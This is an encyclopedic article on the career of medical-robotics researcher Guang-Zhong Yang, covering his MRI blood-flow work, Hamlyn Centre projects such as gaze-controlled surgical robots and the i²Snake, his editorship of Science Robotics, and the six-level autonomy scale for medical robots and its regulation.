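# Guang-Zhong Yang: career and work in medical robotics, from Imperial College London to Shanghai Jiao Tong University

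## Education, academic posts and honours

Guang-Zhong Yang is a computer scientist and engineer who works on medical imaging, sensors and surgical robots. He co-founded and directed the Hamlyn Centre for Robotic Surgery at Imperial College London, was the founding editor of the journal *Science Robotics*, and later founded the Institute of Medical Robotics at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

A surgical robot is a powered, computer-controlled device that holds or moves instruments during an operation, usually under a surgeon's control. The best-known ones are teleoperated. The surgeon sits at a separate console and moves a pair of hand controls, and the robot reproduces those movements with instruments inside the patient. Surgeons use such robots mainly for minimally invasive surgery, in which they operate through small cuts or natural openings instead of one large incision. Working by hand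 through a small cut is awkward because a long instrument pivots where it enters the body, so its tip moves the opposite way to the surgeon's hand. A teleoperated robot's computer can correct for this, shrink the surgeon's movements and filter out tremor.

In *Robotic Innovation in Medical Field*, Chi and Ferdous (2023) date surgical robots to the 1980s, name the teleoperated da Vinci system as the most successful, and put the number installed in China at more than 300. Dou Qi of the Chinese University of Hong Kong told Wang (2025), for *AI Progress to Make Surgical Robots a Bigger Presence in Hospitals*, that surgeons worldwide now use robots in more than two million operations a year.

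Yang came to medical robotics from imaging. He spent most of the 1990s at a London hospital, working out how to measure blood flow with a magnetic resonance scanner.

### Degrees and posts

Shanghai Jiao Tong University has two staff pages for him, which contain conflicting information. The Institute of Medical Robotics page, *Guang-Zhong Yang*, dates most posts to the month, while the School of Biomedical Engineering page, *Guang-Zhong YANG*, gives only years.

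| Degree or post | Shanghai Jiao Tong University, robotics institute page | Shanghai Jiao Tong University, biomedical engineering page |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 1986 | 1982–1986 |
| PhD, Imperial College | 1991 | 1988–1991 |
| Principal scientist, Royal Brompton Hospital, London | October 1991 – April 1999 | 1991–1999 |
| Lecturer, Imperial | April 1999 – September 2000 | 1999–2000 |
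| Reader (the rank below professor), Imperial | October 2000 – August 2001 | 2000–2001 |
| Professor, Imperial | September 2001 – November 2017 | 2001–2019 |
| Dean, Institute of Medical Robotics, Shanghai | From December 2017 | "Founding dean", no date |
| Chair professor, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | From November 2019 | From 2019 |

Yang's first degree was in electrical and electronic engineering and his doctorate was in computer science. At Imperial, he held a chair in medical image computing.

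According to an early conference biography, University of Oxford's *Biographical Details*, Yang was a senior scientist at the Royal Brompton's cardiovascular magnetic resonance unit before becoming its principal scientist, so he cannot have held the higher title for the whole of 1991 to 1999. The biography and the robotics institute's page both date his return to Imperial to April 1999. The biography adds that he led a group in the Department of Computing on visual information processing. By 2010 he was also deputy chairman of Imperial's Institute of Global Health Innovation.

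The larger disagreement is over whether he left Imperial in November 2017 or some time in 2019. The page with the later date wrongly places all his British posts, including the hospital one, in a "Department of Education", which is a reason to be careful with its other entries. But the evidence from outside Shanghai tends to support the 2019 date.

Knight's *Announcement of new Engineering Co-Director, Hamlyn Centre*, published by Imperial, does not name Yang but reported that Ferdinando Rodriguez y Baena became co-director in July 2020, after serving as interim co-director since August 2019. If Yang had stopped leading the centre in November 2017, his post would have been vacant or held by someone else for 21 months before the interim appointment. A departure around the middle of 2019 would leave no such gap, and his Shanghai chair began in November 2019. A Chinese listing of research centres,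 Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *帝国理工手术机器人中心* (2017), listed Yang as head of the Hamlyn Centre on 12 December 2017, but this is weak evidence because directories are often out of date. By June 2020, a third-party directory, Live Forever Club's *Guang-Zhong Yang*, listed him as the centre's former director.

Judging from other people's appointments, Yang most likely started in Shanghai in December 2017 and kept a position at Imperial until 2019. He had already held roles at both universities in March 2015, when his old university made him honorary dean of its biomedical engineering school while he was running the Hamlyn Centre (Shanghai Jiao Tong University, *Professor Guang-Zhong Yang was Engaged as Honorary Dean*, 2015). Both staff pages could be partly right if he gave up the named chair in 2017 but stayed on as director.

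### Measuring blood flow with magnetic resonance

Yang's first prize was for work using phase-contrast magnetic resonance imaging, which measures the speed of blood flow without inserting anything into the vessel.

A magnetic resonance scanner detects a radio signal from hydrogen nuclei, most of them in water. In a magnetic field these nuclei precess, or wobble like a spinning top, at a rate proportional to the strength of the field. The size of their signal makes the ordinary grey picture, and its phase is the angle the nuclei have reached in their rotation.

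To measure velocity, the scanner briefly adds a gradient, an extra field that grows stronger along one direction, and then applies the same gradient in reverse. A nucleus that stays still gains some phase during the first pulse and loses exactly as much during the second. A nucleus in flowing blood has moved in the meantime. It meets a different field during the second pulse, and the two shifts no longer cancel. For pulses of strength *G* and duration *δ* that start a time *T* apart, the phase left over has the size

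φ = γ G δ T v

where *v* is the velocity along the gradient and γ is the constant that links field strength to precession rate. Unevenness in the main field shifts the phase as well, so the scanner takes a second measurement with both pulses reversed and subtracts one from the other. The unwanted shifts drop out and the velocity part doubles, to Δφ = 2γGδTv.

Operators do not work with these quantities directly. They set an encoding velocity, or venc, which is the velocity at which the phase difference reaches π, half a full turn. With reversed pulses, venc = π / (2γGδT), and the velocity in each pixel follows:

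v = venc × Δφ / π

*Paediatric haemodynamic modelling*, a more recent study of circulation in the neck and brain, used a venc of 120 cm/s for arteries. At that setting, a pixel with a phase difference of 60 degrees, or π/3, holds blood moving at 120 × 1/3 = 40 cm/s. The study's pixels were 0.6 mm on a side, an area of 0.0036 cm², so 0.144 millilitres of blood pass through this one each second. Adding up the flow through all the pixels inside the vessel wall gives the flow through the whole artery. *On the feasibility of ultrasound Doppler-based personalized hemodynamic modeling* did essentially this for the abdominal aorta, after tracing the wall on a matching anatomical image.

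Phase repeats every 360 degrees, so a venc that is too low gives false velocities. At a venc of 120 cm/s, blood moving at 150 cm/s shifts the phase by 225 degrees, which is indistinguishable from −135 degrees, and the pixel shows 90 cm/s in the wrong direction. A higher venc prevents this. *Towards a Computational Framework for Modeling the Impact of Aortic Coarctations* used 3 to 6 m/s for patients with a narrowed aorta, where blood speeds up sharply. But a higher venc also makes the measurement less precise. A phase error of one degree means a velocity error of about 0.7 cm/s at a venc of 120 cm/s, and 3.3 cm/s at 6 m/s.

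Yang's own contributions built on this technique. *Guang-Zhong Yang, PhD, FREng*, a speaker biography from the Engineering in Medicine and Biology Society (EMBS) of IEEE, the international engineering association, gives the fullest account. It credits him with methods that "transformed" the measurement of blood flow in living patients, though speaker biographies tend to be generous. One of his contributions was a method for imaging the coronary arteries, which are small and move with every breath. It concentrated the imaging on a limited region and used navigator echoes, quick extra measurements that track breathing, to deal with the motion.

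Another was a way of mapping pressure from flow. Doctors usually measure pressure deep in the circulation by threading a catheter into the vessel. But blood speeds up or slows down only because forces act on it, so a sufficiently detailed record of its velocity fixes how pressure varies from place to place. The link is the Navier–Stokes equation for a fluid of density ρ and viscosity μ, here with gravity left out:

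∇p = −ρ (∂v/∂t + v·∇v) + μ∇²v

Each term on the right can be computed from velocity images taken through the heartbeat. The first term accounts for blood accelerating over time, the second for blood changing speed as it moves along the vessel, and the last for friction. If blood in the aorta, with a density of 1,060 kg/m³, goes from rest to 1 m/s in a tenth of a second, the first term alone is about 0.8 mmHg per centimetre of vessel. The calculation gives only pressure differences between places, not absolute pressure, and it amplifies noise because it relies on rates of change.

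The approach is still in use and under development. *Towards a comprehensive description of relative aortic pressure* presents pressure maps computed for three healthy volunteers and three patients with diseased aortas, and separates the same three components. *Comprehensive Analysis of Relative Pressure Estimation Methods Utilizing 4D-Flow MRI* compares several competing methods, using eight patient cases in its final stage.

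### Honours

Yang received the I.I. Rabi Award of the International Society for Magnetic Resonance in Medicine (ISMRM) for the pressure work. The society gives the award to an outstanding young basic scientist for submitted work, according to Florida State University's *I.I. Rabi Award for Basic Science*. The University of Oxford biography dates Yang's award to 1996 and gives a broader reason for it, "Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance Flow Imaging". ISMRM's online list, *Young Investigator Award Winners*, starts in 2007, so it cannot confirm this.

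Most of his other honours came after he had turned to robots. In July 2010 the Royal Academy of Engineering elected him a Fellow, one of 53 that year. Smith (2010), in *Imperial celebrates five new Royal Academy of Engineering Fellows*, attributed his election to pioneering work in imaging, sensing and robotics for healthcare, and singled out the i-Snake, a flexible instrument for minimally invasive surgery. Three months later *The Times* placed him 83rd in its Eureka 100, a list of important living figures in British science and engineering. Watts (2010), in *Imperial academics recognised in new science rankings*, explained that the newspaper asked the heads of universities, scientific societies and companies for recommendations, and that a panel including its own journalists and a former science minister did the judging.

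IEEE made Yang a Fellow in 2011 "for contributions to medical imaging and robotic surgery" (IEEE, 2011).

He holds five further fellowships, whose dates are harder to establish:

- the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET)
- the American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering (AIMBE)
- the International Academy of Medical and Biological Engineering (IAMBE)
- the City and Guilds Institute
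- the MICCAI Society, the learned society for medical image computing and computer-assisted intervention

Yang's five fellowships differ in kind. Existing Fellows of the MICCAI Society nominate and elect new ones, under the rules in its *Fellowship and Election Process*, whereas engineers apply for fellowship of the IET, a senior grade of professional membership. Yang had the IET fellowship by January 2017, when the Engineering Council's *New Year Honours List 2017* (2017) included it after his name. He had all five by July 2021, the date of *Honorary Professors* from City University of Hong Kong, a university where he also has an honorary chair.

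Yang had received a Royal Society Wolfson Research Merit Award by January 2016, when Imperial's student newspaper, Felix, mentioned it in *Imperial professor to edit robotics journal* (2016). These awards fund British universities' efforts to attract or keep researchers. The Royal Society (2011) described them as lasting up to five years and mainly topping up the holder's salary, usually by £10,000 to £30,000 a year. They are separate from fellowship of the Royal Society, which Yang's biographies do not list.

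The Queen appointed Yang a Commander of the Order of the British Empire (CBE) in the 2017 New Year Honours. The official notice, The Gazette's *Order of the British Empire* (2016), is dated 31 December 2016, so some records may date the honour to 2016. The notice lists him as director of the Hamlyn Centre, with the citation "For services to Biomedical Engineering".

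## The Hamlyn Centre and its research

Imperial announced the Hamlyn Centre for Robotic Surgery on 5 March 2008, with £10 million from the Helen Hamlyn Trust, a charity, and its chair, Lady Hamlyn. The co-directors were Ara Darzi, a professor of surgery, and Yang, who took charge of basic science and engineering (Imperial College London, 2008). They planned to improve keyhole surgery, build miniature robots for treating cancer and find ways of "empowering robots with human intelligence". In April 2012 the centre opened a laboratory for robot-assisted microsurgery with £5 million from the Wolfson Foundation and the National Institute for Health Research.

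Sources disagree about Yang's title. Shanghai Jiao Tong University calls him the founding director, while IEEE EMBS and the World Economic Forum's *Yang Guang-Zhong* call him director and co-founder. Both are defensible, since he founded the centre with Darzi and ran its engineering side from the start, but "founding director" leaves Darzi out. Imperial College London's account of the 2012 opening, *New microsurgery robotics lab unveiled at the Hamlyn Centre*, is also inconsistent, calling Darzi "co-director" and Yang "Director".

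Darzi stayed on after Yang left, and Rodriguez y Baena, a mechanical engineer, took over the engineering half of the job. By mid-2020 the two departments supporting the centre were Mechanical Engineering, and Surgery and Cancer (Imperial College London, 2020). Yang's group had worked in the Department of Computing.

While he was director, Yang also chaired the UK Robotics and Autonomous Systems Network (UK-RAS Network), the academic network for British robotics research. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public body, funds the network. In a talk during UK Robotics Week, reported in Clinical Services Journal's *Surgical robotics*, Yang identified robots for minimally invasive surgery and microsurgery as a key area of development. His Shanghai staff page lists him as chairman of the network's advisory board, which may be the same post or a later one.

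### Perceptual docking

Engineers usually program a robot in advance, using a model of the task and the surroundings. This approach is poorly suited to surgery on soft organs, which move with every breath and heartbeat and change shape when a surgeon touches them. A model made from a scan before the operation soon stops matching the patient, and in 2008 computer vision had great difficulty following tissue as it deformed, which surgeons routinely do by eye.

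In *Perceptual Docking for Robotic Control*, Yang, Mylonas and colleagues (2008) proposed that the robot pick up information from the surgeon's eye movements and behaviour during the operation. The legal and ethical barriers to a surgical robot acting alone were high, which gave them another reason to keep the surgeon closely involved. They considered reading brain activity, but thought this far from practical. An eye tracker was more realistic, and they fitted one inside the console of a da Vinci robot.

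Their system worked in four steps:

1. An infrared light shines on each eye while a camera films it. The position of the light's reflection on the cornea, relative to the centre of the pupil, gives the direction of gaze.
2. The surgeon's two eyes see slightly different pictures, from the two lenses of a stereo camera inside the patient. The tracker finds the point that each eye is looking at, and the sideways shift between these points gives the depth of the tissue.
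3. Software works out the distance between that spot on the tissue and the tip of the instrument.
4. Motors in the hand controls pull the surgeon's hand so that the instrument moves towards the spot, or resist when it heads somewhere unsafe.

The depth calculation in the second step is the standard one for stereo cameras. For two parallel lenses a distance *b* apart, with focal length *f* measured in pixels, a point whose two images are *s* pixels apart lies at depth

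Z = f b / s

If *f* is 1,000 pixels and the lenses are 5 mm apart, a shift of 100 pixels means the tissue is 50 mm away. If the eye tracker is slightly off and gives 90 pixels, the calculated distance becomes 55.6 mm, which is a large error for delicate surgery.

The fourth step shows the difference from pre-programming most clearly. Surgical robots could already enforce "active constraints", or no-go zones for the instrument, but engineers defined these before the operation and they stayed fixed. Yang and colleagues put a virtual barrier over a moving heart surface, with a cone-shaped opening that followed the surgeon's gaze. When people used gaze guidance to follow a deforming surface with an instrument, they pushed through the surface less and followed it more accurately. The paper does not give the number of people tested, so this is more an illustration than a trial.

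### Controlling a camera and laser by gaze

Intention is harder to read from someone's eyes than depth, because people often look at things without wanting anything to happen. In keyhole surgery, an assistant normally holds the camera and moves it when the surgeon asks. A robot doing this job would need to ignore blinks and stray glances.

In 2016, Gras and Yang tried to solve this with a set of timing rules in *Intention Recognition For Gaze Controlled Robotic Minimally Invasive Laser Ablation*. The user switches the camera control on by looking near the middle of the screen for 0.7 seconds. If the tracker loses sight of both eyes for more than 22% of the last 0.3 seconds, the control pauses, and it switches off unless the signal recovers within half a second. Looking away from the screen has a similar effect, with a shorter wait.

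Once the control is on, the camera turns towards the point of gaze. Nothing happens while the user looks inside a central zone of radius *R*. Outside it, the speed rises with the distance *r* from the centre of the screen:

v = v_max (r − R) / (0.5 − R)

Here 0.5 is the distance from the centre to the edge. If *R* is 0.1, for example, the camera turns at half its top speed when the user looks 0.3 from the centre.

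Gras and Yang also changed how the system measured depth. The eye tracker now only selected a region of the picture, and a computer calculated the depth there from the two camera images instead of from the point where the user's lines of sight met. This took half a second, compared with more than five seconds for a full high-definition picture. The robot used the result to hold the camera 60 mm from the tissue and to aim a laser, on a second robot arm, at the spot the user was looking at.

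Eight people tested the system on a plastic model with four targets at different heights. Each person did the task once by gaze and once with a keyboard, in random order. The median time was more than twice as long with the keyboard as with gaze. With gaze control, participants spent an average of 2.87 seconds correcting the laser by hand, mostly because the eye tracker was poorly calibrated.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because no surgeon steers a camera with a keyboard, the laser was a small diode that could not cut anything, and only eight people took part. Gras, Fujii and colleagues (2017) used fairer comparisons in *Gaze gesture based human robot interaction for laparoscopic surgery*. In their system, surgeons started the camera control with a deliberate pattern of eye movements, and they finished their tasks faster than with a human camera assistant or foot switches.

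Yang later made a stronger claim about this work, telling Li (2022), in *Tri-Co Robots for the future*, that his team at Imperial had developed a robot that learned from a surgeon in real time, without pre-programming. The 2016 system responded to gaze in real time but did not learn much from it. Gras and Yang had tuned its timing rules beforehand, using results from more than 20 people, and the rules were the same for every user. The published experiments therefore support the idea of gaze as a control signal better than the idea of a robot that acquires a surgeon's skill.

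Work on gaze continued at the centre. *An eye-tracking based robotic scrub nurse*, from 2021, tested a robot that hands surgeons the instruments they look at. Operations on tissue outside the body took about as long as with a human nurse, though some surgeons became frustrated when the tracker lost their gaze. Gaze control has not become a normal part of surgery. In December 2025, *Automatic and Real‐Time Surgeon's Gazing Point Detection From Surgical Videos* still described a gaze-driven keyhole camera as a future possibility, and noted that camera holders controlled by voice or by hand were already in use.

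### Snake-like robots

A straight instrument can only reach places in a straight line from where it enters the body. The route through the mouth and down the throat bends, so a surgeon with straight tools may have to cut a more direct way in. A flexible endoscope, the tube doctors use to look inside the gut, can follow the bend, but its tip is unsteady and its tools can usually only slide, rotate and grip. Doctors therefore use it mainly for diagnosis and taking samples.

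The centre's first solution was the i-Snake, which the Royal Academy of Engineering singled out when it elected Yang. The tiny motors inside its joints were too weak to push or pull hard at the tip. In *The i2Snake Robotic Platform for Endoscopic Surgery*, Berthet-Rayne, Gras and colleagues (2018) designed its successor, the i²Snake, for ear, nose and throat surgery. They moved the motors outside the patient and connected them to the joints with steel tendons, which work like a bicycle's brake cables.

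The i²Snake is 36.6 cm long and 16 mm wide, with 13 steel vertebrae. Four channels run through it, for a camera with a light, two gripping instruments and either suction or a third instrument. The joints between the vertebrae work in linked groups, so the body has seven independent movements, or degrees of freedom. A robot arm holds the snake and adds an eighth by pushing it forwards. Six degrees of freedom are enough to put the tip at any point and angle within reach, and the other two let the body take different shapes behind the tip. The body can bend into an S or turn back on itself.

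Spare joints also make the robot harder to control. A surgeon moves one hand control and expects the tip to follow, but many different joint movements would produce the same motion at the tip, and the computer has to choose one. The standard way to describe this is with a matrix *J*, which converts the joint speeds q̇ into the speed *v* of the tip. Berthet-Rayne and colleagues used the following formula for the arm that holds the snake:

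q̇ = J\* v + (I − J\* J) q̇₀

*J\** is an approximate inverse of *J*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The first term produces the motion the surgeon asked for. The second takes any other joint motion q̇₀ and removes the part that would disturb the end of the arm. This lets staff push the arm's elbow out of their way during an operation. In a test, the elbow could move tens of centimetres while the end of the arm shifted by no more than 10 micrometres.

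Tendons also cause mechanical problems, because they stretch with use and go slack when a joint changes direction. In a simple joint with its tendon 7 mm from the pivot, 1 mm of slack allows about 8 degrees of unwanted movement. A tip 10 cm beyond the joint can then shift by 14 mm. The instruments' own tendons run through the snake, so bending its body can move the grippers too.

Berthet-Rayne and colleagues tested the control methods in simulation and then on the robot in the laboratory, but not on a cadaver, an animal or a patient. They wrote that every component needed more work before a clinical trial. Five years later, Berthet-Rayne and Yang were still working on how to steer such a robot through a confined space, in *Navigation with minimal occupation volume for teleoperated snake-like surgical robots* (2023). By then Yang was in Shanghai, where he later developed much thinner robots.

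### A hand-held instrument that warns of too much force

The centre also developed small handheld devices. Surgeons who operate on the brain under a microscope usually apply forces of less than 1 newton, and beginners tend to press too hard. In *A “Smart” Force-Limiting Instrument for Microsurgery* (2016), Marcus, Payne and colleagues added a force sensor and a small vibrating motor to a blunt dissector, a hand tool for separating layers of tissue. The handle vibrates when the force passes 0.3 newtons, roughly the weight of 30 grams. The term "force-limiting" is a little misleading, because the instrument only warns the surgeon, who can keep pressing.

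The team first tested the instrument on an artificial brain. Twelve novices, aged 22 or 23, had to expose a model aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The researchers randomly assigned six to use the instrument with its warning on and six to use it with the warning off. Six surgeons with more experience also did the task without the warning. Two assessors scored everyone's technique from video, without knowing which novices had received warnings.

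A surgical trainee then used the instrument on the brain of a live, anaesthetised pig for 12 minutes, switching the warning on and off every 30 seconds. The figures below are medians.

| Test | Highest force | Time above 0.3 newtons | Technique score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model brain, novices, warning off | 4.58 N | 96.9 s | 10.8 |
| Model brain, novices, warning on | 0.64 N | 8.8 s | 11.8 |
| Model brain, experienced surgeons, warning off | 0.79 N | 38.5 s | 26.5 |
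| Pig, one trainee, warning off | 0.74 N | 16.6 s in each 30 s | 24 |
| Pig, one trainee, warning on | 0.44 N | 1.2 s in each 30 s | 24 |

With the instrument, the highest force novices applied fell by 86%, to about the level of the experienced surgeons. Their technique hardly changed, so the instrument reduced excessive force without making them better surgeons overall.

Marcus and colleagues called this "strong preclinical evidence", which seems fair for the model brain experiment but too generous for the pig experiment. The pig experiment involved one person, and its statistics treat 24 short periods of that person's work as separate observations, so they cannot show how other surgeons would do. Neither experiment measured whether gentler handling led to fewer injuries. *Tool-tissue forces in surgery*, a systematic review from 2021, still described building safe force limits into surgical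 devices as something for the future.

### Body sensor networks

Yang's group also monitored people outside the operating theatre using body sensor networks, which are sets of small wearable or implanted sensors that send their readings wirelessly. The group's publications describe a patch that analyses sweat and a sensor that checks the health of transplanted tissue. One of the group's longest-running projects was a sensor worn on the ear to measure how people walk.

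A single sensor worn on the ear can pick up the movement of both legs, because the head moves up and down with each step and sways from side to side. Atallah, Wiik and colleagues (2012), in *Validation of an ear-worn sensor for gait monitoring*, tested a 7.4-gram version on 34 healthy people, using a treadmill that measured the force of each footstep. The sensor's readings accounted for only 36% of the variation in peak force, which is too little to replace the treadmill but shows that the readings were related to the force.

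In *Gait Analysis From a Single Ear-Worn Sensor*, Jarchi, Lo and colleagues (2015) studied the timing of patients' steps. They used singular spectrum analysis, which splits a signal into a slow trend, repeating rhythms and noise. From the rhythm of walking, software can estimate when each foot lands and leaves the ground, and therefore how long each leg carries weight. A patient who spends less time on the left leg than on the right is probably protecting the left.

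The patients had had, or were about to have, a knee replacement or knee ligament reconstruction. Another group had had surgery to rebuild a leg, and the researchers tracked their recovery by measuring the difference between the two sides. Each estimate included a measure of its reliability, so that doctors could discount doubtful readings when patients walked freely outside a laboratory. Jarchi and colleagues concluded that the sensor could make it possible to assess patients at home.

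Later researchers found weaknesses in this approach. *Detection of Gait Events Using Ear-Worn IMUs During Functional Movement Tasks* (2025), a study from Cambridge, notes that a related method by Jarchi had to average many steps and did poorly in other tests. The Cambridge team tried two newer methods on 68 people, 18 of whom had conditions that affected their movement. Turning was the hardest task. Among people without such conditions, an existing method detected 91.4% of the moments when a foot left the ground during a turn, and the team's own method detected 98.7%.

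The idea has outlasted the original device. Some earbuds and hearing aids now contain motion sensors, and in 2025 *The Effect of Hearing Aid Amplification on Gait Parameters* used ear-worn sensors to study how hearing aids affect walking. The study's software had measured stride duration to within about 12 milliseconds in earlier laboratory tests.

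## Science Robotics and the levels of autonomy for medical robots

While co-directing the Hamlyn Centre, Yang became the first editor of *Science Robotics*. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes *Science*, announced the new journal in October 2015, and Felix reported Yang's appointment in January 2016. *Prestigious robotics journal to be led by Imperial researcher* (Mendoza and Scheuber, 2016) gave July as the launch date, but the first issue appeared on 6 December, according to the CMU Robotics Institute (2016).

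Yang told Li that he launched the journal with Marcia McNutt, a former editor-in-chief of *Science*, and that they coined its motto, "Science for Robotics and Robotics for Science". The motto means using discoveries in basic science to build better robots, and using robots to make discoveries, for example in the deep sea or in cell biology. It is also the title of the launch editorial, in which Yang, Bellingham and colleagues (2016) promised to cover the social implications of robots as well as hardware and software.

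Yang probably stopped editing the journal by the middle of 2022, but the exact date is unclear. In 2020 he was still speaking for its editorial board. dblp's *Science Robotics, Volume 7* (2022) lists editorials about the journal's aims signed by Bradley Nelson, a founding member of the board, in July and October 2022. Yang was still calling it "our journal" that November. By May 2024 the journal had a new editor, Amos Matsiko, and Nelson was its chief scientific adviser, according to an author note by the two men.

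### The ten grand challenges

In January 2018 Yang and a panel of experts published a list of ten problems for the field, *The grand challenges of Science Robotics* (2018). Kennerley, in *10 challenges for the future of robotics*, explained them in plain language:

1. new materials and manufacturing methods, to replace motors and gears
2. robots that imitate living things or contain living cells
3. better batteries and other sources of power
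4. swarms of simple robots that work together
5. finding the way in extreme, unmapped places
6. artificial intelligence that can learn and recognise its own limits
7. control of machines by brain activity
8. social interaction with people
9. medical robots
10. ethics and security

Items 1 to 7 are technologies that many kinds of robot could use, while social and medical robots are applications. Kennerley identified the variety of human anatomy as a major difficulty in medicine. The last item covers job losses, who is responsible for what a robot does, and unethical uses of AI by employers, courts and governments.

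Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney who was not involved, agreed about ethics but told Cosmos, for *The 10 “great challenges” for robots*, that "the challenges lack vision" and would not draw young people into the field. He would have preferred a concrete goal, such as a robot that finds life on another planet's moon, or one that picks up, washes and folds a teenager's clothes. The criticism is fair, since most items on the list are research areas with no point at which anyone could call them solved. Yang might have agreed about the laundry, since in 2022 he used folding clothes as an example of something that is easy for a child but hard for robots, because cloth changes shape.

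### Six levels of autonomy

Yang's most influential contribution to the journal was a two-page editorial, *Medical robotics*, published on 15 March 2017. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) pointed out that engineers had defined levels of automation for cars but not for medical robots, and proposed six levels "as one possible framework". The twelve authors included a science fiction writer and a White House technology fellow, but most ran robotics or surgical research groups.

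The editorial came out of a meeting in Washington, which it dates to 1 February 2016. Halcyon, which hosted the meeting, gives the date as 31 January 2017 in its notice of *Medical robotics* (2017). The dates are almost exactly a year apart, so one of them may have the wrong year.

At each level, the robot takes over something that a person did at the level below. Yang and colleagues gave a stitching example only for Level 2. The other stitching examples in this table are based on their definitions of the levels.

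| Level | What passes from human to robot | A row of stitches |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Nothing. The robot follows commands, though it may scale movements down. | The surgeon makes every stitch at the console, and the instruments copy each movement. |
| 1: Robot assistance | Some of the guidance. The human keeps continuous control. | The surgeon makes every stitch, but the hand controls resist if the needle heads for a blood vessel. |
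| 2: Task autonomy | The movements of one task. The human starts it and steps in if necessary. | The surgeon marks where the row should go, then watches the robot sew. |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | Planning the task. The human chooses or approves a plan. | The robot measures the wound and offers stitches 3 mm or 5 mm apart. The surgeon picks one, and the robot sews without close oversight. |
| 4: High autonomy | Medical decisions, under a qualified doctor's supervision. | The robot decides whether to use stitches or staples and closes the wound, while a doctor supervises it like a trainee surgeon. |
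| 5: Full autonomy | Supervision. The robot needs no human. | The robot does the whole operation alone, including the stitches. |

The biggest change for the surgeon comes between Levels 1 and 2, where control stops being continuous. At Level 1 the needle moves only when the surgeon's hands do, while at Level 2 the surgeon gives an instruction and then waits, ready to intervene. Yang's perceptual docking system was at Level 1 because it resisted unsafe movements while the surgeon kept steering.

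Some of the definitions are loose. One example for Level 3 is a powered artificial leg that senses when its wearer wants to move and adjusts by itself. The wearer does not choose or approve a plan, so the leg does not really fit the definition. Yang and colleagues wrote that some devices had already reached Level 3, but they did not name any surgical ones. They placed Level 5 "in the realm of science fiction".

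### Who approves a robot that makes medical decisions?

The levels were meant to help with a regulatory problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device, but it does not regulate the practice of medicine, which Yang and colleagues described as a matter for medical societies. This division works as long as a device and its user are separate. As The Register explained in *Accept for a second that robot surgeons exist*, the FDA can approve a scalpel without considering who will use it, because somebody else checks the surgeon's skill.

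A robot at Level 5, and possibly at Level 4, is a medical device that also practices medicine. The FDA could establish that its arm is sterile and stops when it should, but deciding when to cut is a matter of medical practice. Yang and colleagues suggested that the FDA certify the design as safe and that the medical establishment license the robot, as it does human surgeons.

They offered this only as "one possibility" and did not say what the robot's examination would consist of. The analogy with a human licence is also imperfect, because a surgeon's skills change little in the year after an exam, whereas a software update could change every robot of one model overnight. A robot's licence would presumably have to cover one version of its software, which the editorial does not discuss.

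Yang and colleagues also worried about cost. Surgical robots usually reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), which is stricter and requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. Yang and colleagues put the average cost of bringing a device to market at about $31 million through 510(k) and $94 million through PMA, and the average time at 10 and 54 months. They warned that small companies might not be able to afford PMA if greater autonomy meant their robots needed it.

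The comparison between 10 and 54 months overstates the difference in time, because the first figure runs from a company's first filing to clearance, while the second runs from its first communication with the FDA until the product is on the market. The text attributes the figures to a "2014 survey", but the reference list gives 2010, which would make them seven years old when the editorial appeared. The Advanced Medical Technology Association, which represents device manufacturers, published the survey, and the companies surveyed have an interest in describing the regulator as slow and expensive. The figures may still be right, but they are weak evidence for how much a robot would cost to approve today.

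The editorial also raised the risk that surgeons will lose basic manual skills as robots take over routine work. This matters most at Levels 2 to 4, where patient safety depends on a human who can step in. Yang and colleagues expected the public to accept more risk from medical robots as self-driving cars became common, but gave no evidence for this.

### Sorting real robots by level

The most thorough test of the scale came seven years later, in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024). The team searched FDA databases for surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023, including older robots with new clearances. One researcher screened 37,981 records by hand and identified 49 robots. The team then gave each robot the highest level that any of its functions reached, using a modified version of Yang's scale.

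| Level | Robots | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 |

The three robots at Level 3 mill bone for knee and hip replacements, take samples from the prostate, and harvest hair follicles for transplants. All three came to market through 510(k), so greater autonomy has not yet led to the stricter process that the editorial warned about. Lee and colleagues saw a danger in 510(k) because each new robot only has to resemble an earlier one, so a series of small changes could add up to a very different machine. The FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015 because it considers the systems it clears to have no autonomy.

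Lee and colleagues' count uses a modified version of Yang's scale. Yang and colleagues put teleoperated robots at Level 0, but Lee and colleagues reserved Level 0 for tools with no robotic parts and moved teleoperation up to Level 1. Many of the 42 robots they counted would therefore be at Level 0 under the original definitions. *Robotic Ultrasound Imaging* (2023) keeps closer to the original and describes commercial surgical robots as "solidly resting at Level-0", so the same da Vinci robot can be at Level 0 in that paper and Level 1 in Lee and colleagues' count.

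At the higher levels, the disagreements are about more than labels. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) places robotic bone milling at Level 4, but the surgeon approves the plan and the robot then carries out a programmed sequence. That sounds more like Level 2 or 3. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) cites the 6% of cleared robots at Level 3 and describes them as capable of tasks such as stitching. None of the three robots in that group stitches, and Yang gave stitching as an example of Level 2. If specialists cannot agree on how to classify a machine that has been on the market for years, a regulator could not safely base legal requirements on the level alone.

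### Risk and rival scales

A robot with a high level of autonomy is not necessarily high-risk. The hair-transplant robot is at Level 3, and if it goes wrong, the patient may lose some hair. Xinhua's *Across China* (August 2026) reported on a robot that doctors in Xiamen had used to repair a valve in the beating heart of a 74-year-old. The surgeon controlled it from a console and called it a precision tool, not an autonomous one. It would be at Level 0 or 1, but a mistake could kill the patient.

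Yang and colleagues acknowledged that Level 3 could mean very different things for a surgical robot and a robot that helps at home, and that medical robots, unlike cars, vary almost without limit in their tasks, surroundings and risks. They called for general categories to describe these differences but did not supply any. Lee and colleagues similarly concluded that risk depends on the procedure.

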